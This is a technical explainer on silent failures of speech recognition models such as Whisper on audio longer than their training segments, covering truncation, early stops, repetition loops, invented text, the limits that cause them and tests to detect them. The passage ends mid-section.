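# Speech recognition on audio longer than the model's training segments: silent failures, how to detect them and how to prevent them

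## What the failure is and the terms needed to follow it

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Most current recognisers are neural networks trained on pieces of audio, called training segments, that are paired with transcripts. These segments tend to be short, often 30 seconds at most, while the meetings, interviews and medical consultations that people want transcribed can run for an hour. A model's training length is the length of the longest segment it was trained on. Given more audio than that at once, a model can produce a badly wrong transcript, and the program around it may well return that transcript as normal output. This is called a silent failure because the program gives no error or warning.

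The most widely used model of this kind is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. Radford, Kim and colleagues described it in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). Its training segments are 30 seconds long. Newer models are more accurate, but in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) counted about 4.6 million monthly downloads for one version of Whisper, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open rival.

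### One clip, four ways to fail

A model trained on 30-second segments may correctly transcribe a 45-second clip of one person speaking 112 words without a break. If it doesn't, the transcript will probably be wrong in one of four ways.

The software may truncate the clip, which means cutting it before the model processes it. At an even pace the speaker says about 75 words in the first 30 seconds, so the transcript contains those words but not the last 37. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) reports that this happened with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. In a check, its processor kept exactly 30 seconds of both a 43-second and a 90-second input.

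The model may also receive all 45 seconds, write the first 14 words correctly, and end the transcript there, which is called an early stop. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure in a commercial service. Microsoft Azure's default model stopped transcribing during the long pauses of people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage. Pauses triggered the failure, so this case isn't evidence that long audio causes early stops, but it shows that a service in everyday use can stop before the speaker has finished.

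In a repetition loop, a model may transcribe the first 60 words correctly, for example, and then repeat the same three words until something stops it. *Murmur* (2026) reports loops in VibeVoice-ASR, a recogniser that can process a long recording in a single pass. The model looped in 5 of 48 runs on one set of meeting recordings, and never on a recording shorter than 30 minutes. The same recording could succeed in one run and loop in the next. These loops occurred on long audio, but this doesn't establish that they occurred because the audio exceeded the model's training length.

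The last possibility is fluent text unrelated to the speech, such as 30 words thanking viewers for watching a video when the speaker was describing a kitchen fire.

These failures can occur without raising an error. Programs raise errors when a file won't open, an array has the wrong shape or memory runs out, but here every step works as its programmers intended. A truncated clip is still a valid 30-second clip. A transcript that stops early ends with the same marker as a complete one. A loop and an invented paragraph are both text, which is all the next program requires. To catch these mistakes, a program would have to compare the words with the audio, and a basic transcription program doesn't.

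### From sound to text

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder uses those vectors to generate text.

The input is a digital recording at 16,000 samples a second, so 30 seconds of sound is 480,000 numbers. Software converts these into a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands over time. Each column of the spectrogram, or frame, summarises 25 milliseconds of sound, and a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, so 30 seconds produces 3,000 frames. The frames then pass through two small filtering layers. The second moves forward two frames at a time, which halves the count to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. The model then adds a position encoding to each one, a pattern of numbers that marks its place in the sequence. Without it, a transformer (the type of network that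 Whisper uses) would have no information about order.

The 45-second clip has 4,500 frames and 2,250 positions, but Whisper has encodings for only 1,500 positions, so the standard model never processes the whole clip at once. The software around it either drops the last 15 seconds or splits the recording into windows, short pieces that it transcribes one at a time. Other encoder-decoder models compute position encodings for any length and can process all 2,250 positions at once, even if they were trained on no more than 1,500. In those models, exceeding the training length can lead directly to an early stop, a loop or unrelated text.

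The decoder works like a language model with access to sound. It writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its sequence opens with a few markers for the language, the task and whether to include timestamps. At each step it takes the tokens so far and the encoder's vectors, and assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. In the simplest procedure the software picks the most probable entry, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

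P(transcript | audio) = P(token 1 | audio) × P(token 2 | token 1, audio) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, audio) × …

The model stops transcribing when it outputs an end token, which is in the same vocabulary as the words and competes with them to be the next output. An early stop happens when the model outputs this token too soon, and a loop happens when it keeps outputting other tokens instead.

A loop finally stops when it reaches a limit on output length. For Whisper, the configuration file in Hugging Face's *Update `max_length` param* gives 448 decoder positions and a maximum length of 448 tokens. OpenAI's decoding function has a separate default cap, which is derived from the decoder's context size according to documentation on Mintlify, so anyone who needs the exact figure has to check the software they run. The example clip should stay well below 448 tokens, since its 112 words would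 make only 336 even at three tokens a word. But a loop can keep going until it reaches the limit. If the first 60 words use about 80 tokens, there is room left for roughly 120 repeats of a three-word phrase. The limit also cuts off legitimate text when someone treats a long recording as a single input. In the forum thread *The output sequence length of Whisper ASR model*, a user with a large audio file describes getting output of the same length every time, whatever value they set.

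### Why training segments are short

Training segments are short partly because of memory. In a transformer encoder, every position exchanges information with every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Each attention computation involves 2.25 million pairs for a 30-second segment (1,500 positions) and about 5.1 million for the 45-second clip. Ten minutes of audio (30,000 positions) involves 900 million pairs, 400 times as many as the 30-second segment, though the audio is only 20 times as long. Newer implementations avoid storing all the pairs at once but still have to compute them. Training also needs more memory than transcription because it must keep intermediate results to update the model.

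The other reason for keeping training segments short is that a longer segment is more likely to contain a transcript error, and one error then spoils more audio. A segment is useful only if its text matches its audio, so somebody has to know which words were spoken in it. Radford and colleagues gathered 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, split it into 30-second segments and paired each one with the matching part of the transcript. They found that many transcripts were incomplete or out of step with the audio.

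### Counting the errors

The standard measure of a transcript's quality is word error rate, or WER. An evaluator aligns the output with a correct reference transcript, using as few changes as possible, and counts the words that the model replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker says "the clinic opens at nine on Monday" and the model writes "so the clinic opened at nine Monday". The transcript has one insertion ("so"), one substitution ("opened" for "opens") and one deletion ("on"). The reference has seven words, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%.

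Evaluators usually strip punctuation and standardise spelling in both texts before they count errors. On several datasets, Radford and colleagues saw WER fall by as much as half after standardisation, usually because of a quirk such as a reference that puts a space inside contractions.

Here are the four failures of the 112-word clip, on the assumption that no repeated or invented word happens to match a spoken one:

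| Failure | Transcript | S | D | I | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | the first 75 words | 0 | 37 | 0 | 33% |
| Early stop | the first 14 words | 0 | 98 | 0 | 88% |
| Repetition loop | the first 60 words, then three words 120 times | 52 | 0 | 308 | 321% |
| Unrelated text | 30 words that nobody spoke | 30 | 82 | 0 | 100% |

WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of insertions. The truncated transcript has the lowest WER of the four, but may well be the hardest for a reader to catch because every word in it is correct. WER also doesn't measure whether the meaning is preserved. In an example from Mei and colleagues, "metrics" and "the mets" both score 50% against the reference "the metrics", though only the first keeps its meaning.

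### Recognisers without a free-running decoder

Some designs have no end token. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) models assign each frame of audio either a piece of text or a blank, and the software then merges repeats and removes the blanks. Transducer models also move through the audio frame by frame, but they use a small extra network to take into account the text produced so far. In both designs, the transcript ends when the frames run out, so an end token cannot stop it early. These models still lose words when they output a long run of blanks over real speech.

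Speech LLMs feed encoded audio into a large language model, which generates the transcript token by token until it produces an end token. They can therefore stop early or loop, as encoder-decoder models can. The audio encoder can also impose a hard limit on input length. Qwen2-Audio's encoder, for example, has 1,500 positions, the same number as Whisper's.

*DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) compares a CTC baseline, which uses the frame-by-frame design, with a speech LLM trained on utterances of up to 20 seconds. It tests both on audiobook sentences joined into longer recordings. At one minute, the two performed equally well. At five minutes, the CTC model was slightly worse, with a WER of 3.71% against 2.6% and 2.97% for two versions of the speech LLM. At 20 minutes, it was much better, at 12.37% against 33.12% and 38.48%. This is a single experiment on spliced read speech, and the CTC model also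 deteriorated, so the result shows at most that the frame-by-frame design reduces the problem at extreme lengths.

### Invented text in short clips

Whisper also outputs text that nobody spoke when the clip is well within its training length, typically over silence, music or noise. This differs from a length failure, though the two are easy to confuse because both can put fluent nonsense into a transcript. When there is no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so any word is an error and WER is undefined because N is zero. The 45-second example contains 112 spoken words, and the model loses some or all of them.

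The no-speech problem is common enough to confound any study of long audio, because a long recording with quiet stretches can come back with invented sentences for reasons unrelated to its length. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper large-v3 produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of plain room tone and 97% of 600 music clips. Barański and colleagues also tested Whisper on sounds without speech in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites their rate for large-v3 as 40.3%. The rates probably differ because of the choice of sounds and the settings, since Zolkepli ran the decoder without the usual retries.

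The study that drew wide attention to invented text also used short clips. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) sent 13,140 segments of interview speech, averaging 10 seconds, through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The speakers included people with and without aphasia. The researchers reasoned that invented text tends to change from run to run, so they compared two runs on the same audio to find candidates, then checked those by hand. One speaker had said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed roughly that, then added cooking instructions, which differed between April and May.

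About 1% of the transcriptions, 312 in total, contained invented phrases or sentences. They came from 187 segments, and 38% of the 312 included something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or a false appearance of authority. The true count is likely higher, because the check would have missed any invention that was identical in both runs. By December 2023 only 12 of the 187 segments still produced inventions, so the 1% is best treated as a historical figure. The researchers found no comparable inventions from five competing companies' services on the same 187 segments, but the comparison is biased against Whisper because they had picked the segments for its failures.

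In a follow-up by the same group, Mei and colleagues used longer clips, averaging 39 seconds for speakers with aphasia and 71 seconds for the others. Whisper invented text in at least 0.9% of them, in transcripts from October 2023. Invention was less likely in longer clips, but this doesn't show that long audio is safer. The regression holds the number of words fixed, so a longer clip also has fewer words per second, and OpenAI's software splits long recordings into windows. Neither study measures what happens when a model has to process more audio at once than it saw in training.

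## Finding out how much audio a model and its software really accept

When the transcript of a 45-second clip ends after 30 seconds, any of four limits could be responsible, and each needs a different fix.

The training length describes the audio a model learned from, and no code enforces it as an input limit. If a model can take in longer audio, it will, and any resulting errors appear in the transcript as an early stop, a repetition loop or unrelated text.

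Some models also keep their position encodings in a position table of fixed size. The 45-second clip needs more positions than Whisper's table has, so code that passes the whole clip straight to the encoder should fail with an error, which is easier to notice than a silent failure.

To avoid that error, developers often have the preprocessing code, which turns the recording into a spectrogram, truncate every clip to the length of the table. The model never receives the rest of the audio, so no later setting can recover the missing words.

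The cap on output tokens can also cut a transcript short, possibly mid-sentence, even if the model received all the speech. The result looks just like a transcript of truncated audio. Raising the cap can fix this, but it can't recover audio that the preprocessing code discarded.

People probably confuse these limits because three of them fall at 30 seconds in Whisper:

| Limit | Whisper's value | Where to look | Usual result of exceeding it |
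|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 30 seconds | model card or paper | early stop, loop or unrelated text, if the model accepts the audio |
| Position table | 1,500 positions, or 30 seconds | `max_source_positions` in the configuration | an error, unless other code shortens the audio first |
| Preprocessing cut | 30 seconds by default | `truncation` and `chunk_length` in the preprocessing code | truncation |
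| Output cap | at most 448 tokens | `max_new_tokens` or `max_length`, and `max_target_positions` | text that breaks off |

### One clip, three outcomes in the same library

Many Python programs run Whisper through Hugging Face's Transformers library. The library's *Whisper* documentation page says that the feature extractor, which computes the spectrogram, truncates audio at 30 seconds by default. It also pads shorter clips to that length. A 12-second clip, a 45-second clip and an hour-long interview therefore all become 3,000 frames, and the next step in the program cannot determine how long the original audio was.

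The extractor's limit is 480,000 samples, which is 30 seconds only at 16,000 samples a second. If a program loads a recording made at 48,000 samples a second and neither converts it nor states the rate, the extractor keeps only the first 10 seconds and treats them as 30 seconds of speech at a third of the real speed. Hugging Face strongly recommends stating the sampling rate in every call to prevent such silent errors.

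A program can turn truncation off. The sample code in *Whisper*, OpenAI's model card for large-v3-turbo, does this and also requests timestamps. When Transformers receives more than 3,000 frames, it switches to a long-form method that transcribes the recording in successive windows. This method requires timestamps, and Transformers raises an error if the program hasn't requested them. The error message, which users quote in the forum thread *Inference API error with Whisper, return_timestamps parameter*, mentions both the 30-second threshold and the missing setting. With truncation off, the 45-second clip therefore either goes through in full or causes an error, instead of losing its last 15 seconds.

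People often try raising the output cap first. In the forum thread *Why not print the entire text of the audio*, the user wadexiao set it to 8,000 tokens for a recording of about 210 seconds and still got text for only the first 30 seconds. Another user set it to 4,000 for a two-minute recording and got the first 15 or 20 seconds. The second user's program called the feature extractor with its default settings, which discarded most of the recording before the cap could matter. Those settings don't explain why the text ended even before 30 seconds, so the model may also have stopped early. Wadexiao's case is harder to explain, because that program was set to process the audio in 30-second pieces. Another participant ran similar code on an audio file from the thread and reported that it worked.

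Old advice about length limits can also be out of date. A participant in the discussion *Models only transcript a small part and then gives up* explained in an early reply that Whisper truncates anything over 30 seconds and that support for longer audio was still planned. Transformers has since added that support.

### What the check on Qwen2-Audio established

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* reports that Qwen2-Audio's processor kept only 30 seconds of two longer recordings. The paper calls this limit architectural, but the cut it observed happens in the preprocessing code. The size of the model's position table explains why the limit is 30 seconds, and it also means that turning off the cut wouldn't be enough for the model to accept longer recordings.

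Answers lost to the cut can't explain most of the 47-point accuracy gap that the researchers attribute to untrimmed recordings. Qwen2-Audio correctly answered 33.3% of questions about stated facts when the recordings ran from 31 to 55 seconds, compared with 80.1% on a different set that the researchers had trimmed to 30 seconds. The processor discards everything after 30 seconds, so the model received 30 seconds of audio in both conditions. The researchers also checked where the answer occurred for 24 of the 30 questions in the long set, and only one answer fell after the first 30 seconds.

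The synthetic voice in the long recordings doesn't explain the difference in accuracy either, since the model scored 90.9% on trimmed synthetic speech. The two sets used different passages, and 30 questions is a small sample, so the cause is still unclear. Checking the processor gave much better evidence than comparing accuracy did, and it took only two files.

### Models whose limits fall at different points

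Canary-Qwen-2.5B is a speech LLM that NVIDIA released in July 2025. NVIDIA's model card, *canary-qwen-2.5b*, gives a maximum training duration of 40 seconds and a maximum training sequence of 1,024 tokens, which must hold the prompt, audio and transcript. It adds that the model may be able to process longer sequences, but perhaps less accurately. By this description, longer audio is not cut to the training length. NVIDIA split recordings into 40-second pieces when it tested the model's accuracy for different groups of speakers.

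The 45-second clip is longer than any audio in training but well within the longest sequence. The encoder produces 12.5 audio tokens a second, so the clip's audio takes up about 563 tokens. If each word needs about 1.3 text tokens, its 112 words add roughly 150, for a total of a little over 700. At the same speaking pace, a recording would also exceed the sequence length after a little more than a minute.

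NVIDIA's sample code for transcribing a file caps the output at 128 new tokens, a third figure that could mislead someone testing this model. At 1.3 tokens a word, that is about 98 words, which the speaker in the example reaches after 39 seconds. Someone who ran this code unchanged on the 45-second clip would see the text end almost exactly at the training length, and could wrongly conclude that the model can't handle more than 40 seconds.

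The same problem is larger in Audio Flamingo 3, another NVIDIA model, which transcribes speech and answers questions about sound. According to NVIDIA's *Audio Flamingo 3*, the model processes audio in 30-second windows up to a total of 10 minutes, and the software truncates anything longer. The company also lists a maximum output of 1,024 tokens, and its basic sample code allows only 500. Ten minutes of speech at the pace of the earlier example would need about 2,000 tokens, so the transcript would end after about five minutes with a cap of 1,024 and after about two and a half with a cap of 500. A separate example on the same page, for different software, allows 4,096 tokens, so 1,024 may not be a hard limit.

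For Voxtral, a speech LLM from Mistral, Hugging Face gives limits of 30 minutes for transcription and 40 minutes for other audio understanding, both within a context of 32,000 tokens. The limits probably differ because a transcript takes up more of the context than a short answer about the recording. They describe how much audio the model can process, and the segments it was trained on could be shorter.

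Behaviour can also depend on how a program calls the model. NVIDIA's *Canary 1B v2* describes an encoder-decoder model whose software automatically splits long recordings into pieces that overlap by one second. It does this when a program submits a single file, or several files longer than 40 seconds with a batch size of one, so that the model processes them one at a time. A developer who tests one long file and then runs the real collection in batches of 16 may therefore have tested with automatic splitting that the production system lacks.

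### Limits and missing safeguards in serving software

Companies often run models through a separate serving program that accepts requests over a network and adds its own limits. For example, the open-source server vLLM rejects audio files larger than 25 MB by default, according to its *Speech to Text APIs*. File size is a poor guide to duration, though. An uncompressed 16-bit mono recording at 16,000 samples a second reaches 25 MB in less than 14 minutes, while an MP3 at 64 kilobits a second takes about 55 minutes. A file under the limit can therefore still be far longer than the model's training segments.

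A different setting controls duration, and vLLM's code sets it to a maximum of 30 seconds per clip by default. If the configuration allows splitting, the server splits longer audio. Otherwise it rejects the request. A developer can set the maximum to "None", which removes the limit and turns off splitting. This is the riskiest choice for a model with no fixed position table, because the server would send it audio of any length without a warning.

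Product descriptions don't always make clear which software handles long audio. NVIDIA offers a version of Whisper for its own serving software. NVIDIA's *whisper-large-v3* describes it as a model for short audio files that is compatible with OpenAI's method for long ones. A customer would need to find out whether the server applies that method or the customer's own program has to.

OpenAI's hosted models are harder to examine. During 2025, users repeatedly complained that gpt-4o-transcribe, one of its transcription models, returned shortened transcripts. Some said it stopped after eight or nine minutes, and another asked whether the maximum was 1,500 seconds (25 minutes). These reports don't establish where the loss occurred. A 25-minute limit couldn't explain a transcript that ends after eight minutes. An output cap of around 1,700 tokens could, at the example's speaking pace, but so could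 the model ending its output early.

Serving software may also lack safeguards that people think of as part of Whisper. OpenAI's original program checks each window for signs of silence, repetition or low confidence, and can discard the text or try again. The model file doesn't include these checks. In September 2026, Zolkepli reported that vLLM has no settings for the three checks' thresholds or for whether the previous window's text should influence the next.

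Earlier copies of the server's code and documentation support this. vLLM's request code from May 2026 contains none of the four settings. According to its description of the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, a value of zero makes the model retry automatically at higher temperatures until certain thresholds are met. OpenAI describes its own service in almost identical words. But a developer's note in vLLM's code lists support for those thresholds as work still to do, so vLLM seems to have copied the description without implementing the feature. vLLM does have a general repetition penalty, but it makes repeated words less likely even when the speaker did repeat them.

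Even without these settings, a program can check for failed segments by requesting the detailed response format. vLLM then returns a confidence score and a measure of repetitiveness for each segment, along with suggested thresholds for treating the segment as failed. The caller can apply these thresholds and resend the audio if a segment fails. The caller can't run the silence check this way because, according to the June 2026 documentation, the detailed format doesn't support the no-speech probability, although the sample response on the same page includes one.

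Other services provide these controls. Cloudflare's hosted Whisper has settings for silence and repetition, and lets the caller stop earlier text from influencing later windows. Two companies running the same Whisper model can therefore return different text for the same difficult recording.

### How to find the limit of a particular system

The model card and the configuration files are the first places to look for the four limits, which are best recorded separately. The files should be those for the exact version in use, since the values in general documentation may describe another size of model. The units also need checking. Whisper's limit of 1,500 corresponds to 30 seconds of audio, because it applies after the filtering layers have halved the number of frames. Hugging Face describes it as a maximum number of spectrogram features, which would be 15 seconds at 100 frames a second. If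 the card gives no training length, the paper may, and if neither does, the value should be treated as unknown.

The next test measures how much audio reaches the encoder. It uses clips of 20, 45 and 90 seconds and records the number of frames at the point where the program calls the encoder. For Whisper, the clips contain about 2,000, 4,500 and 9,000 frames of sound. If all three measurements are 3,000, the program has padded the first clip and truncated the others. If the program splits recordings into windows, it will call the encoder several times. The total number of frames across those calls, excluding padding and counting any overlap once, should then match the length of the recording.

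A customer of a hosted service can't take this measurement, but can put a known sentence after the supposed limit and check whether it appears in the transcript. The sentence should use ordinary words in an order that nobody could guess, such as "eleven brass owls crossed the bakery roof", so that the model can't produce it from context. It should be in the same voice and at the same volume as the rest of the recording, and its words shouldn't appear in any prompt. To test a 30-second limit, the customer can place the sentence at about 35 seconds, with more speech after it.

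The test also needs a second copy with the sentence at 10 seconds. If the model transcribes the early sentence but not the late one, the loss depends on position. If it misses both, the problem may be the sentence or the recording. This comparison is necessary because transcripts can end early for reasons unrelated to any limit. The user IDontKnowWhatToNameMyself got about two words from clips shorter than 30 seconds, and the participant who looked into it concluded that the model had stopped at a long silence between two sentences. Long pauses in the test recording could have the same effect, so it is best to avoid them.

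If the late sentence is missing, recording the same script at a faster and a slower pace can help show why. If preprocessing cuts the audio, the transcript will end at the same second of each recording, so the faster one will yield more words. If an output cap is the cause, the transcript will end at about the same word at both paces. If the end point follows neither pattern, the model is probably stopping early.

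If a sentence placed late in the recording appears in the transcript, the system processed the audio at that point, but a system that works in windows could still have skipped something earlier. Placing different sentences at several points in a longer recording helps detect such gaps. The test should run the same way as the production system, with the same batch size and settings.

Finally, the log should record whether decoding ended because the model produced its end token or because the software stopped it at the output cap. Sample code usually strips the end token before showing the text, so the raw tokens have to be saved first. If the software has already removed the end token, a token count equal to the cap almost certainly means that decoding stopped there. vLLM's basic response contains only the text and usage information, with no reason for stopping, but its detailed response includes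 the tokens for each segment. Another test is to change the cap and run the same file again. If the transcript gets longer or shorter with the cap, the cap was responsible.

These tests should be repeated after any software update, even if the model is the same. In April 2025, users of Hugging Face's hosted Whisper got the timestamp error on files longer than 30 seconds, which had worked the day before. Requesting timestamps made no difference, as they describe in *Inference API error with Whisper, return_timestamps parameter*. The service later accepted long files again, but one user then had to state the audio format because the service had stopped detecting it.

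## Why transcripts break down beyond the training length

A speech recogniser can handle long recordings if it was trained on long segments, but its transcripts collapse when it has learned only from short segments and receives much longer ones. Flynn and Ragni (2026), in *Beyond the Utterance*, trained CTC models on segments of ten different lengths, from 10 seconds to an hour, and tested each with the same amount of context it had in training. On recordings of company earnings meetings, the model with about 22 minutes of context had a WER 11.5% lower, in relative terms, than the model with 10 seconds. More context brought no further gain, but the transcripts didn't collapse.

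Researchers have traced the errors to the position encodings, the attention that links the decoder to the audio, the encoder, and the decoder's use of its own earlier text. Several key experiments from 2015 to 2020 used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Transformers have since largely replaced these networks, and newer experiments support only parts of the older explanation.

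### Positions outside the training range

Whisper uses absolute position encodings, which give each position its own fixed pattern. A model that calculates these patterns from sine waves can produce one for position 1,501 or 15,000, but the rest of the network has not learned to use it.

Many newer models use rotary encodings instead. Before the network compares two positions, it rotates pairs of numbers in their vectors by an angle that grows with the position. If q is the vector from position m, k is the vector from position n, and R(p) is the rotation for position p, the comparison gives

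score = R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

The score depends on the distance n − m between the two positions, not on their absolute values. Two sounds two seconds apart therefore have the same positional relationship at the start of a recording and ten minutes into it.

This removes one source of unfamiliar input, but distances longer than the training segments are still new. Each pair of numbers rotates at its own speed. With common settings (a base frequency of 10,000 and vectors of 64 numbers), the slowest pair turns by about 0.0076 degrees per position. At Whisper's rate of 50 positions a second, that is at most 11 degrees within a 30-second segment and up to 17 degrees in the 45-second clip. Training never included this pair's angles between 11 and 17 degrees. The fastest pair doesn't have this problem because it completes more than 200 full turns in 30 seconds, so training covers its full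 range of angles.

*Moonshine* (Jeffries, King et al., 2024) describes a small recogniser that shows the limits of rotary encodings in practice. Its training segments were mostly between 4 and 30 seconds long. The researchers tested it on 10- to 55-second clips of TED talks and saw notably more errors from invented text, particularly in clips longer than the training segments. The model also tended to repeat itself on very short clips, such as someone saying only "Yes" or "Okay", which pushed the WER for those clips above 100%. The researchers suspect this happened because fewer than 0.5% of its training examples were shorter than a second.

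The same paper contains an experiment on Whisper that people could easily mistake for a test of long audio. The researchers removed the silence that normally pads short clips to 30 seconds and ran tiny.en, a small English-only version, on 2,611 clips of audiobook speech, none longer than 30 seconds. Without padding, a 10-second clip has only 500 positions, so the software has to choose which 500 of the 1,500 encodings to use. They tried both ends of the table:

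| Input | Encodings used for a 10-second clip | WER over all clips |
|---|---|---|
| Padded to 30 seconds | 1 to 1,500 | 5.21% |
| No padding, first part of the table | 1 to 500 | 107.38% |
| No padding, last part of the table | 1,001 to 1,500 | 18.45% |

With the first part of the table, many transcripts ended in repetitions, even though the software used beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts at each step (here five) instead of choosing only the most probable token.

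Whisper had used every encoding in this experiment throughout its training, so unfamiliar positions can't explain the errors. The input lacked the silence that normally follows a short utterance. The decoder may rely on that silence, or on the audio reaching position 1,500, to determine when to end the transcript. This would also explain why the last part of the table worked better, since the audio then reaches position 1,500. Jeffries and colleagues conclude only that Whisper's training examples were all exactly 30 seconds long. Their experiment shows that an unfamiliar input length can cause loops even when the clip is short, but it can't show how Whisper would handle longer input because the table has no further encodings.

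Flynn and Ragni's comparison of encodings also didn't test audio beyond the training length, since each model was trained on segments as long as its test context. Rotary encodings gave the lowest error rates on every dataset. On an hour-long radio programme, models with sine-wave encodings or none got worse once the context exceeded 1.4 minutes, and with an hour of context they did worse than with 10 seconds. The researchers suggest that these models couldn't easily filter out earlier speakers and topics. They saw a similar decline when they joined unrelated TED talks, and training a model on joined recordings didn't prevent it.

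*Exploring Length Generalization For Transformer-based Speech Enhancement* (2025) tests the effect of position encoding more directly, in models that clean up noisy speech. Models with relative encodings, which represent distances, coped better with audio longer than their training segments than models with absolute encodings. These models don't write text, so they can't stop early or loop as recognisers can. A relative encoding probably helps recognisers too, but Moonshine's errors show that it isn't enough.

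### Losing track of the place in the audio

The decoder gets its information about the audio through cross-attention. At each step it compares its current state with every encoder vector and gives each one a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of position j = exp(score j) / [exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score n)]

The decoder receives the average of the encoder vectors, weighted in this way. In a correct transcription, the largest weights move steadily from the beginning of the audio to the end, but the formula doesn't require this. If a speaker says "the kitchen" twice, both places can get high scores unless the vectors also encode their position.

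Longer audio also spreads the weight over more positions. If the correct position scores 8 points higher than every other position, it gets 67% of the total weight among 1,500 positions, 57% among the 2,250 positions of the 45-second clip, and 9% among the 30,000 positions of a ten-minute recording. Real scores are less uniform, but the correct position still needs a larger lead to keep the same share as the number of positions grows.

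*Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2015) is an early study of where attention goes when it fails. The researchers trained a recurrent model to recognise phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, in sentences that mostly lasted less than 5 seconds. The model got 18.7% of the phonemes wrong on ordinary test sentences. The researchers then joined up to 15 sentences, either different ones or copies of the same one. To separate attention errors from other errors, they forced the decoder to output the correct phonemes and recorded where the attention weights fell at each step.

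The model followed the audio up to about 120 phonemes when the recording repeated one sentence, and about 150 when it contained different sentences. In longer recordings it typically aligned the first 40 or so phonemes correctly, jumped to the end, and then cycled over the last 10 phonemes. Chorowski and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to track its approximate position relative to the start of the recording, and that this worked only for lengths that occurred in training.

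The researchers then gave the attention mechanism the weights from its previous step so it could continue from the same place. This version also failed on long recordings at first, but in its case the weights were no longer concentrated on any particular position. The researchers attributed this to the many irrelevant positions, each of which takes a small share of the weight. When they limited the search to a stretch of audio around the previous position, the phoneme error rate stayed at about 20% even for 11 joined sentences.

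Spliced sentences are an artificial test, but Google researchers later found a similar weakness on real recordings. In *A Comparison of End-to-End Models for Long-Form Speech Recognition*, Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019) trained several recurrent models on YouTube segments of at most 17.28 seconds. They tested the models on 296 videos lasting 2 to 9 minutes, which they first split at silences into pieces ranging from a few seconds to a few minutes.

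| Model | How it chooses where to attend | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | weighs all positions freely | 67.1% |
| Monotonic attention | scans forward and picks one position | 55.6% |
| Gaussian mixture attention | calculates how far to move forward at each step | 18.8% |
| Transducer | moves through the audio frame by frame | 12.0% |

Deletions accounted for 63.2 of the 67.1 points of WER for soft attention, and insertions for 0.7. The model transcribed part of the speech and left out the rest. Difficult audio can't explain this, because the same model's WER fell to 13.3% when the researchers cut the pieces to at most 16 seconds. The transducer scored 13.2% on those shorter pieces, so the two designs differed greatly only when the input was long.

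All the models in the table used the same encoder design, which suggests that most of the gap came from the attention and the decoder. Preventing the attention from moving backwards wasn't enough, because monotonic attention can only move forward and still had a WER of 55.6%. The much better result for Gaussian mixture attention suggests that a model also has to advance at the right pace, since skipping ahead loses words even if the order is correct.

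### What happens when the edges disappear

These older experiments leave open how a modern decoder determines its place in the audio. *Segmental Attention Decoding With Long Form Acoustic Encodings* (Swietojanski, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for a recogniser built at Apple. Cross-attention produces the same result if the encoder's vectors are shuffled, unless the vectors themselves contain clues about their order. In a short segment, some of these clues come from the edges. The first vector has no audio before it and the last has none after it, so both ends have distinctive patterns that a decoder trained on separate segments can learn to use as landmarks.

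To test this, the researchers had the model transcribe the same segments of TED talks under two conditions. In the first, the encoder processed each segment by itself. In the second, it processed the continuous recording, so each vector could draw on up to 11.52 seconds of earlier audio and just under a second of later audio. In both conditions, the decoder received only the vectors for the segment it had to transcribe. The WER rose from 5.1% in the first condition to 295% in the second, even though more context should make transcription easier. The model had difficulty producing the end token and transcribed the same stretch repeatedly until it reached the output cap.

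The researchers then trained some models on longer segments, made by joining neighbouring segments into pieces of up to two and a half minutes. They trained some on segments whose vectors included information from the surrounding audio, and gave some explicit position codes that restarted at the beginning of each segment.

| Training | WER, segment alone | WER, with surrounding audio |
|---|---|---|
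| Original | 5.1% | 295% |
| Longer segments | 4.9% | 295% |
| Longer segments and position codes | 5.0% | 145% |
| Longer segments and surrounding audio | 4.9% | 40.3% |
| All three changes | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Longer segments made no difference on their own, probably because a long segment has edges too. The two partial remedies failed in different ways. With position codes, the model produced longer and more coherent sentences but still had trouble stopping. With surrounding audio in training, it produced the end token more often but also dropped more words. Following the order of the audio and recognising its end seem to be partly separate problems. The original model also improved greatly, to 14.5%, when a CTC model helped score the candidate transcripts, which fits this explanation because CTC aligns the text with the audio frames.

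The segments were the same length in both conditions, so this isn't direct evidence about clips longer than the training length. It is still relevant to encoders that can use only a limited stretch of audio around each position, because positions in the middle of a long clip have no edges within that stretch. In Whisper's encoder, every position can use the whole input, including its edges. Swietojanski and colleagues say that this kind of encoder reduces the problem but is known to be sensitive to differences in duration between training and use.

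### Encoders that fit short segments too closely

Transducers can also fail on long audio, even though they have no end token and no cross-attention that could jump to the wrong place. Those two features therefore can't be the only causes of failure. Transducers handled long audio well in Google's 2019 comparison, but a year later Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues found that they could fail, and looked for the part responsible, in *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio* (2020).

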